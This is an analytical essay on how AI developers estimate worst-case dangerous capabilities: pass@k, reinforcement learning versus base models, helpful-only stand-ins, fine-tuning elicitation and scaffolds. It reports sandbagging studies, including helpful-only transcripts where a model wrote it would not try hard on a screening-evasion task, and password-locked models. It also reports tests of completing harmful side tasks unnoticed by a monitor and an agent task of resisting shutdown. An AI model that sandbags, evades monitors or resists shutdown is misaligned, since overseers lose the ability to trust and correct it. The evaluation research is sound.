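METR's tasks allowed one submission each. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries looks almost the same on such a test as a model that never succeeds, but the two pose different risks. Researchers separate them with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

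pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (p) and the model makes 256 independent attempts (k), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^256, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 92 percent.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |
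| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test. The result is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at least once in k attempts.

Even a large k can't rule out a low success rate. If a model fails 256 times out of 256, its true success rate could still be slightly over 1 percent, and someone who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testing agents with a large k also takes a lot of compute. Repeating METR's experiment with 256 attempts at each task could use about 25 billion tokens per model.

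### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Much of the improvement in reasoning models since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the model's solutions, for instance against the known answer to a mathematics question or a set of tests for code, and rewards the correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches a model to solve problems that its base model could not.

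The researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions were clearly better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

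Post-training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of its attempts, and post-training raises that rate to 60 percent on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 2 to 30 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

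Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions easier to obtain but added no new ones. They also found that the base models assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained versions wrote. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a method known as distillation, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

One objection is that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many attempts give it more chances to be lucky. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another model check the reasoning and counted only solutions with both correct reasoning and a correct answer. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.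 Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read solutions by hand. Of 25 very hard school problems that their base model got right, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. That is a small sample from one fairly easy test, so luck may matter more elsewhere. Sound reasoning matters less for many dangerous tasks, because a working attack program is dangerous even if the model's explanation of it is wrong.

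Another reply was that the earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. Liu and colleagues argued this in 2025 with ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained for longer. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss at high k.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (September 2026), Yang retested ProRL and other public models with stricter statistics. The points on a pass@k curve come from the same set of attempts, so separate error bars at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang required evidence, across the whole curve, that the trained model did better than its base model at low k and worse at high k. Of nine trained models tested under the usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine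 had been central to Yue and colleagues' case.

The length limits also distorted the comparisons. Base models tend to write longer solutions, and a solution cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 30.6 percent of its attempts, compared with 12.2 percent for a trained version. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems. Two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them ProRL, did fall behind their starting model once the models were allowed enough attempts per problem, somewhere between 11 and 63. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. The starting models had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so this was not a comparison with pure base models.

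Yang did not confirm most of the earlier crossings, but that does not refute them. A test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss as small as the one estimated for ProRL. In a larger experiment, Yang trained a base model with four variants of reinforcement learning and made up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

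These losses came from the 2 to 3 percent of problems on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer and stopped finding the right one. On average, the training improved the chance of solving hard problems. For example, ProRL's starting model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After the training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Gains and losses can also cancel out in the total. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed 256 times before training. Some became solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the gain did not show in the overall score. As the arithmetic above suggests, some of the problems that seemed unsolvable may have had a low but nonzero success rate from the start.

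An agent can be limited in how many steps it takes per attempt, as well as in how many attempts it gets. Finding the nationality of a film's director, for example, takes one search for the director's name and another for the nationality, so an agent allowed only one search per attempt can't do it reliably however many times it tries. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches in each. On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches in each, reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 77 to 81. Training instead on expert examples of the same practice problems lowered it to 73.

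Zhai and colleagues interpret the result as a real expansion of what the agent can do, though a fairly small one. The trained agent solved five questions that the original never had, and no longer solved one that the original had. On mathematics problems, which the training had left out, it gained three and lost three, so changes of about this size can occur without any relevant training. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measured a later stage of post-training than the step from base model to chat model.

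Part of the disagreement disappears when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, and has only about a 0.4 percent chance of completing it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the model will complete the task about once in 13 attempts. Testers would have recorded the task as impossible before this training, even though the training taught the model no new kind of step.

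### What this means for a test of the base model

If Yue and colleagues are right, a developer could screen a base model for danger before reinforcement learning starts, because a task that the model never completed in thousands of attempts would probably stay out of reach afterwards. The 50-step example shows why this screening would be hard to do on long tasks. On short questions, testers can make enough attempts to find rare successes, but on a long intrusion into a computer network they would see only failures, whether the model needed to be more reliable at each step or lacked a necessary skill.

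If the critics are right, even unlimited attempts by the base model would not show the most that models trained from it could do. The developer would have to test again after post-training and whenever it changed the training.

Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, weakens the early test whichever side is right. Both Yue and colleagues and their critics accept that a model can learn from solutions it could not have produced itself. Anyone with the base weights could use distillation, and companies combine several kinds of post-training in a single product. The experiments also mostly used models of at most 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, because larger models cost too much, so they are weak evidence about what a leading company's far larger training runs add.

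The losses Yang found matter for the opposite inference, from the chat model to the base model. A developer might find that its chat model fails a dangerous task and publish the base weights, assuming that a less trained model must be less capable. That assumption would usually be right for a single attempt. But the task could be one of the few that post-training made harder, and someone with the base weights could make thousands of attempts. A developer that publishes both sets of weights has good reason to test both.

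### When many attempts help an attacker

A high pass@k score is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to look for the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness. In effect, pass@k measures a model paired with a perfect checker that takes no effort to use.

Some attackers can check their attempts automatically. A person trying to break into a program, for example, can run each attack against a private copy and see within seconds whether it worked. Even if only 1 percent of attempts succeed, making 256 of them might cost little and take an afternoon. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated attempts and searches guided by a checker are most valuable for problems like these, where the model can produce the right answer but rarely does. Testers who report only the average success rate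 of single attempts will understate the risk for such tasks.

Repeated attempts are of little use when each one has to be tested in a laboratory. Suppose a model writes a working procedure 1 percent of the time and each trial takes two weeks. An attacker who tried the procedures one after another would need about 100 trials on average, which would take almost four years and require materials and laboratory skill. An expert could discard many bad procedures by reading them, but someone with that expertise needs the model less. Repetition also helps little when the first failure may alert the victim, as in an attack on a live network or an attempt to deceive a particular person.

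Many cases fall between these because the attacker's checker makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises every correct answer but also accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones. From 256 attempts at a success rate of 1 percent, it would accept two or three correct answers and about 13 wrong ones. The attacker would have about 15 candidates to test instead of 256. That could make an otherwise infeasible laboratory project feasible, though slow, so testers need to estimate how much time and money checking takes, and how accurate it is, for each kind of harm before they choose k.

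### "Only a predictor"

Some people think base models are safe for a different reason, which is that they have no goals of their own. On this view, a base model is a simulator. Given a story about a thief, it writes what the thief might do next, but it doesn't share the thief's goals and will continue a story in which the plan fails as readily as one in which it succeeds. In January 2023, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that one possible conclusion is that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about, though further training might make it simulate an agent with dangerous goals.

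Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked out the idea in more detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare pretraining to learning to predict what a camera will show, where the camera is the whole process that collects text from the internet. A prompt acts as a condition, and the model predicts what would probably follow, given that the prompt's text exists. They assume that the model makes the best prediction it can at each point and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such models would not try to take over the world's computers to improve their predictions, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that".

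That exception means that a model that is only a predictor is not necessarily safe. METR's base-model agent was this kind of predictor. Its prompt described an agent with a task and showed how such an agent writes its commands, and the scaffold ran whatever command the model predicted next. The model doesn't need a goal of its own, because the prompt supplies one. If the model predicts a command that deletes a file, the scaffold deletes the file. In one family of METR's tasks, the agent had to keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down.

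The argument still supports a claim about propensity. If a base model really has no lasting aims, it is less likely to pursue something nobody asked for. But a criminal who writes the prompt doesn't need the model to have aims. Even the claim about propensity needs evidence beyond how the model was trained. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, "there is nothing we can safely do with it", because it might behave in any way in unfamiliar situations. They also worry that a model might start predicting the output of another, malicious AI system without its users noticing. That seems more likely as AI produces more of the text on the internet, and when developers deliberately add records of agents to the pretraining data.

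One could argue that base models are too erratic to be dangerous, since the predicted agent may lose track of its task or turn into a different character halfway through. METR's 5 percent is consistent with this. But this is a claim about what the model can't do, so it needs the same support as any other inability argument, including serious work on the prompts and enough attempts. A day or two of prompting in 2024 is far less than that requires.

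### Refusals, and direct tests of base weights

When a chat model scores zero because it refuses dangerous questions, the score is no evidence of what its base model can do, since most of the refusing comes from post-training.

Base models refuse some requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, several base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Chatbot conversations in newer pretraining data may explain this, but older models sometimes refused too. Pythia 12B, pretrained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt merely labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. According to the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, it refused all of them once the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant. The added description can't have changed what the model knew, and an attacker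 can write a different prompt, so a base model's refusals are no better evidence of inability than a chat model's.

Testers can avoid refusals by measuring which answer a base model assigns the highest probability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this method, among others, to test 6.9-billion-parameter models without instruction tuning for knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers had trained some of the models on ordinary data and others on data with relevant texts filtered out. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the public multiple-choice test they started from, so a score of about 50 percent by a model trained on ordinary data was weak evidence of knowledge. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a separate test they scored each answer without showing the model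 the alternatives.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did much worse than the others on tests of dangerous knowledge and about as well on general ones. Their ignorance largely withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards added in post-training, such as refusals. A low score on these base weights is therefore reasonably good evidence about later versions that have to answer from memory, but poor evidence about versions that can look things up. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. The tests covered factual knowledge and not the ability to carry out a plan, so they don't show what an agent built on the same weights could do.

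Filtering may also work less well for other kinds of model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that a published model of genetic sequences had abilities someone could draw out of its weights that its low scores in ordinary use had understated. Scale AI, where several of the researchers had worked, cautions that these abilities are still too modest and unreliable for anyone to turn them easily into a weapon.

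## Helpful-only and fine-tuned versions as stand-ins for the worst case

A low score from a model with refusal training may reflect refusal instead of inability, and sometimes even the model's answers don't show which. A model can describe a pathogen in general terms, leave out the key step, and get the same score as a model that couldn't provide it. Anthropic calls this "refusal-based underperformance".

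Developers use a helpful-only version to tell whether a model failed a test because it refused or because it lacked the ability. If the helpful-only version also fails, refusals were probably not the reason. The finished versions of Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both refused to run simulated influence campaigns. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did very well at them, but Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 remained well below what an autonomous campaign would need. Refusals were therefore hiding a substantial ability in Mythos 5.1 and much less in Opus 5. Anthropic placed the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, between the other two.

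### The substitution argument

No customer can use a helpful-only version, so its score matters only as evidence about other configurations. Developers reason that if this version is at least as capable as anything a user could get out of the released model, then users will also fail at the dangerous tasks it fails. In the earlier notation, this requires s(h) ≥ S(b) for every actor they are worried about, where h is the helpful-only configuration.

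A stand-in can represent the worst case only if it seriously attempts every task and its weights hold at least as much ability as the released ones. Testers also have to give it prompts and tools as good as an attacker's, and as much computing time. Removing the refusal training helps only with the first condition, getting the model to attempt the tasks.

The actor may get around the refusals or steal the weights. Developers take theft seriously. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, though it did not think such states were prioritising these attacks.

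In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation FAR.AI define a "pre-mitigation model" as one that refuses nothing and is at least roughly as capable as the finished model on subjects where neither would refuse. A developer can check the capability condition by running both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the helpful-only version does worse at ordinary organic chemistry, it is a poor stand-in for tests about chemical weapons. The researchers ran a similar check on Meta's Llama 3 models. After fine-tuning to be helpful-only, the models refused much less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Those questions mostly test recall, so the result is weaker evidence about long tasks.

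Developers often train a model for several aims at once, so there may be no point in training when it has all its abilities but has not yet learned to refuse. In that case, they have to make the helpful-only version separately, and it can differ from the released model in more than its refusals.

Open refusals are the easiest difference to allow for. Suppose a helpful-only version scores 40 percent and openly refuses 5 percent of the tasks. Without those refusals, it would have scored at most 45 percent. Testers can't set a similar limit for half-hearted answers, because they don't know which answers are half-hearted.

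An early snapshot is harder to correct for, because the training it missed can add or remove abilities. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A stronger snapshot helps an inability argument, since its failures carry over to the weaker release. If the snapshot is weaker, its failures are little evidence about the release, and testers can't know whether it is stronger or weaker without comparing the two versions.

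### The biology tests of Mythos 5.1

Several of the tests Anthropic used to reach its verdict on chemical and biological weapons tended to trigger refusals, so it took some of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated tests for new kinds of weapon on the final model, which could attempt them without refusing because those tests resemble ordinary biotechnology.

| Test | Version | Result |
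|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (known weapons) | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores in this group | 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable |
| Designing DNA fragments that pass a supplier's safety screening (known weapons) | As above | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |
| Expert red teaming (known and new weapons) | Generally the earlier helpful-only snapshot | No expert rated the model at the level of a world-leading specialist |
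| Predicting and designing RNA sequences (new weapons) | Final model | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (new weapons) | Final model | Beat a standard protein model by reasoning alone |

Anthropic states in its summary of findings that it ran all of these evaluations on the final snapshot, but its detailed account contradicts this. The detailed account is easier to believe because it explains why Anthropic needed another version.

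The choice of version matters little for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, because Anthropic already treats the model as having reached it and a weak stand-in could only have made the scores too low. The DNA screening score was low, but Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work in a laboratory and plans to drop the test.

The choice of version matters a great deal for CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of weapon, because that verdict depends mainly on weaknesses that red teamers reported in the helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are "somewhat more pronounced" in that version than in the released model. If so, the snapshot was weaker than the released model in the respects that decided the verdict, and the argument for using it as a worst-case stand-in fails. Anthropic does not explain the difference. One possibility is that training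 a model to comply with every request also makes it more willing to go along with a bad plan.

Anthropic answers that similar weaknesses are easy to observe in the final model. It considers the experts' findings relevant, accepts that the mismatch "modestly" lowers its confidence, and says it is working to close the gap. This defence is reasonable if the weaknesses are nearly as severe in the final model, but Anthropic gives no figures comparing the two. Better prompts and scaffolds reduced some of the problems, but the lack of new ideas and the gaps in knowledge persisted.

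Changing versions between releases also makes it hard to follow a trend. In June, Anthropic ran its crop-disease planning exercise on the final Mythos 5. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists beat all three teams that included a plant specialist, which Anthropic called the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single evaluation. In September, the specialist teams did slightly better. By then, participants in Anthropic's human-run tests were generally using the helpful-only snapshot, and there were five teams instead of six. The weaker result could be due to the model, the version tested or the participants.

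*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. Its main criticism is that the verdict depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Two of those three found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0 out of 4, so replacing one chemist could change the overall impression. The reviewers also object that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks.

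Refusals were not a problem in the RNA test, but the reviewers suspect that a larger budget would have raised the model's score. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic also ran a second version of the test with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The old reports may account for much of the gain, but the standard run clearly did not reach the model's limit.

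### When the stand-in holds back

A helpful-only version can retain some refusal behavior. In both its June and September releases, Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version occasionally refused, considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

The June investigation gives the most detail. Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 on automated tests for known weapons. Researchers then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low cut-off. In six, the helpful-only version wrote about whether to refuse, then decided to make a proper effort. In two more, both from the DNA screening test, it wrote that it did not intend to try very hard to evade the screening. In the ninth, a model properly declined to cheat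 on a speed measurement.

Eight of 1,700 transcripts is about 0.5%. That average slightly understates the concern, because the two most worrying cases came from the same test. Mythos 5 had produced working designs for only two of the ten pathogens on that test, and reluctance could explain some of the shortfall. Anthropic points out that evading the screening conflicts with making the fragments assemble properly, and that models make similar compromises just to finish the task.

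Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking the overall effect was small. First, the doubts the model wrote down did not seem to make its work materially worse. Second, the helpful-only version tends to point out the limitations of its answers, so an expert working with it would notice any hesitation and press further. This reason is convincing for red teaming, but in an automated test there is nobody to press further. Third, several of the most important tests did not look harmful, so they would not have triggered reluctance. That was a good argument in June, when the final model's performance in the planning exercise was a major part of the evidence. It is weaker for September's CB-2 verdict, which relies on red teamers who asked for help with explicitly catastrophic scenarios.

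Anthropic had not directly compared the dangerous capabilities of the June helpful-only version and the final model, though it expected them to be broadly similar. It did compare their behaviour in about 1,450 simulated investigations of each, and the two took harmful actions on their own initiative at similar rates. The helpful-only version was less consistent. It would write that an AI shouldn't assist with misuse and then assist.

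In September, Anthropic repeated the search for sandbagging on 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 and 300 cyber transcripts from the ordinary version. None scored above 1 out of 10. If at least 0.6 percent of the helpful-only runs had contained recognisable sandbagging, a random sample of 500 would have had about a 95 percent chance of including an example. Frequent, recognisable sandbagging is therefore unlikely.

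The grader can judge only what the model writes, so it could miss concealed sandbagging. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The sample also came from automated tests, so it did not include the red-teaming sessions behind the CB-2 verdict.

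### Training the model on the task

A helpful-only version has been trained to comply, but not specifically to do the dangerous task. Someone with the weights could add that training, so a developer estimating the worst case has to consider it too. Training on the task is also the usual check for sandbagging.

Researchers can measure how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities only if they know which abilities are hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations of a task was often enough to fully recover the hidden performance without the password. Training on one task could also recover abilities at others, even ones locked with a different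 password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning often still worked, though less dependably.

These results are encouraging for anyone using fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities, but a password lock is an artificial form of concealment, and the models were not trying to resist retraining.

*The Elicitation Game* later tested a more robust lock, which made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Prompts could still recover the hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning worked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built models that underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored these models' full performance, but it sometimes raised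 honest models' scores too. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding something. This hardly matters for a worst-case estimate, because an attacker benefits from the improved performance whatever caused it.

Fine-tuning isn't always the best way to approximate the worst case. Anthropic tested how often Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring program noticing. With ordinary prompts and its reasoning visible to the monitor, the model almost never succeeded. Fine-tuning it on successful examples from a different test environment raised the success rate somewhat but also made it decline the side task more often. An automated search for a better prompt raised the rate more, to 9.2 percent. When the monitor could not see the reasoning, the rate was 14.4 percent.

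This is consistent with the password experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues got their clearest results with good demonstrations of the ability they wanted to recover, whereas Anthropic deliberately kept its final test out of the training data. Together, the results suggest that a developer should try both prompting and training and use the higher score. Anthropic would have underestimated what Mythos 5 could do if it had stopped after fine-tuning.

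### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The stakes are highest when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because it can't take them back. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version that a capable attacker might make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

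They went further than a helpful-only version by training the model to be as capable as possible in two areas. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company's servers, and of open-weight models from other developers.

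The specially trained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both areas. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The comparison with o3 is an inability argument. If the strongest version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could build is weaker than o3, and o3 is below the threshold, then gpt-oss is below it too. Using a specially trained version makes the first premise much more convincing than comparing two ordinary chat models would. But a mistake in the assessment of o3 would undermine the conclusion. The argument also assumes that attackers won't soon do much better than OpenAI's own researchers did.

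The comparison with other open-weight models instead supports the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risk. This can be a good reason to release one model, but it is dangerous as a general rule because each developer could take the previous release as its baseline and add a little more risk. After enough releases, the available models could cross a threshold without any single release appearing to make much difference. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem because it uses a fixed level of capability as the baseline.

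### Publishing results with and without safeguards

Outsiders can follow this kind of reasoning only if developers report results for both versions. Bowen and colleagues argue that each answers a different question. Results without safeguards estimate what someone could do after getting past the protections, and results with them indicate how well the protections work. The combination determines what the developer should do next:

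| | The finished model reliably refuses | The finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to offer online or as open weights | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Tests find dangerous ability** | May be safe to offer online with restrictions; the developer must protect the weights | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

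Bowen and colleagues recommend conservative safety margins, since the tests behind the upper row may have missed an ability.

One might object that if a model can't do anything dangerous, its developer doesn't also need to show that it refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that the next model might be dangerous, and that its developer should find out beforehand whether the safeguards work. This is a good reason to run the extra tests, but it concerns future models, and skipping the tests doesn't make the current release any less safe.

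When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they found that few developers published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards in place. Anthropic tested what it called a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often it still refused, and did not report results for the finished model. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused requests. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the finished versions, so they could not make the comparison themselves.

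Anthropic's 2026 system cards are considerably more informative, but their wording is still imprecise. They describe the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, although it sometimes refused requests. For Opus 5.5, they refer to a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". Neither description shows how much reluctance remained. A refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests would be more useful than these descriptions.

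Bowen and colleagues tested four leading models of 2024 to illustrate why both measurements matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the finished models almost never refused. To measure willingness, they rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

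| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge but differed greatly in how often they refused requests. Refusal rates alone would group o1 with the two less knowledgeable models, but a thief who removed its refusals would have gained more from it than from either of them. The numbers are rough, since 10 to 15 percent of 39 requests is only four to six.

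Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and not a safety assessment, but they go too far in suggesting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open-weight models if 60 percent accuracy were the limit. The models' scores came from finished versions answering multiple-choice questions without any special training, so they are lower bounds on capability, and a decision to publish weights requires an upper bound.

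FAR.AI's *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measured the difference directly by comparing models with and without their safeguards, which was possible because it used the open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The gap was wider for larger models, presumably because they had more dangerous knowledge that they refused to share. If the pattern continues, a low score from a safeguarded model will become less informative as models improve.

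Creating a helpful-only version gives the developer another dangerous set of weights to protect. Bowen and colleagues recommend strict limits on who can access the helpful-only version. The added danger is probably modest for a company that already stores the finished model's weights. A thief who took those could remove the refusals with a little further training, so taking the helpful-only version instead would only save that step.

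## From chat to agent: how far the scaffold changes what a model can do

A model that never refuses can still fail a test because the program around it, the scaffold, is poor. If the scaffold cuts off a long file or loses the record of what the agent has already tried, the attempt may fail whatever the model knows, and the tester may conclude that the model lacks the ability. A developer who relies on a low agent score is therefore also assuming that no attacker could build or download a scaffold that would raise the score much. The evidence on how much scaffolds matter looks contradictory. Moving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to one commercial scaffold nearly doubled its score in one comparison and made no difference in another.

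### What the scaffold does between the task and the answer

The standard loop is ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works like the agent that repaired the charity's web server, except that the model also writes a brief piece of reasoning before each action.

Even a loop this simple needs a way to handle memory, because a long job produces more text than a model can read at once. The scaffold in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) deleted the oldest messages, except the instructions, when space ran out. Other scaffolds have the model summarize its history, a feature called autocompaction. Both methods can lose details the model needs later.

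METR's Triframe scaffold has the model deliberate more before each action. One copy of the model advises on strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the action with the highest rating. For the web server, the proposals might be to read the log, restart the machine or restore yesterday's backup, and the raters would presumably rate reading the log highest because it can't make anything worse. The drawback is that each action takes several calls to the model.

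Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested two designs that plan further ahead. In the planner-then-executor design, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then receives the plan and the tools in a fresh prompt and carries it out. In the Planner-Actor-Rater design, a planner splits the task into parts, an actor does them, and a rater reviews the progress and either accepts it or asks for a revision. This rater checks work the actor has already done, whereas Triframe's raters compare actions before any are taken.

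OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are commercial scaffolds for programming. Codex is close to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent works in a simple loop, but it can start helper agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both scaffolds give the model much longer instructions than METR's do, including advice to keep a to-do list. Each company has also optimised its product for its own models, so one would expect both to perform better than a general-purpose loop.

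### Four comparisons

METR tested that expectation in February 2026 by running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex. Two months earlier, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team behind a public leaderboard for AI agents, had reported a large gain from Claude Code. Pimpale and colleagues compared low and high effort on one model, and Starace ran three scaffolds on five models.

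| Source | Tasks | Model | Scaffolds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software tasks that human experts have also done | Opus 4.5 | ReAct and Claude Code | Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of resamples |
| METR | The same | GPT-5 | Triframe and Codex | Codex ahead in 14.5% of resamples |
| *CORE-Bench is solved* | Reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code and data | Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent and Claude Code | 42% and 78% |
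| Pimpale and colleagues | Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simple scaffold and best public one | About 33% and 62.2% |
| Starace | General research questions (GAIA, second of three levels) | Claude Opus 4.7 | ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater | 56% and 84% |

METR's results are in a unit called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

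P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

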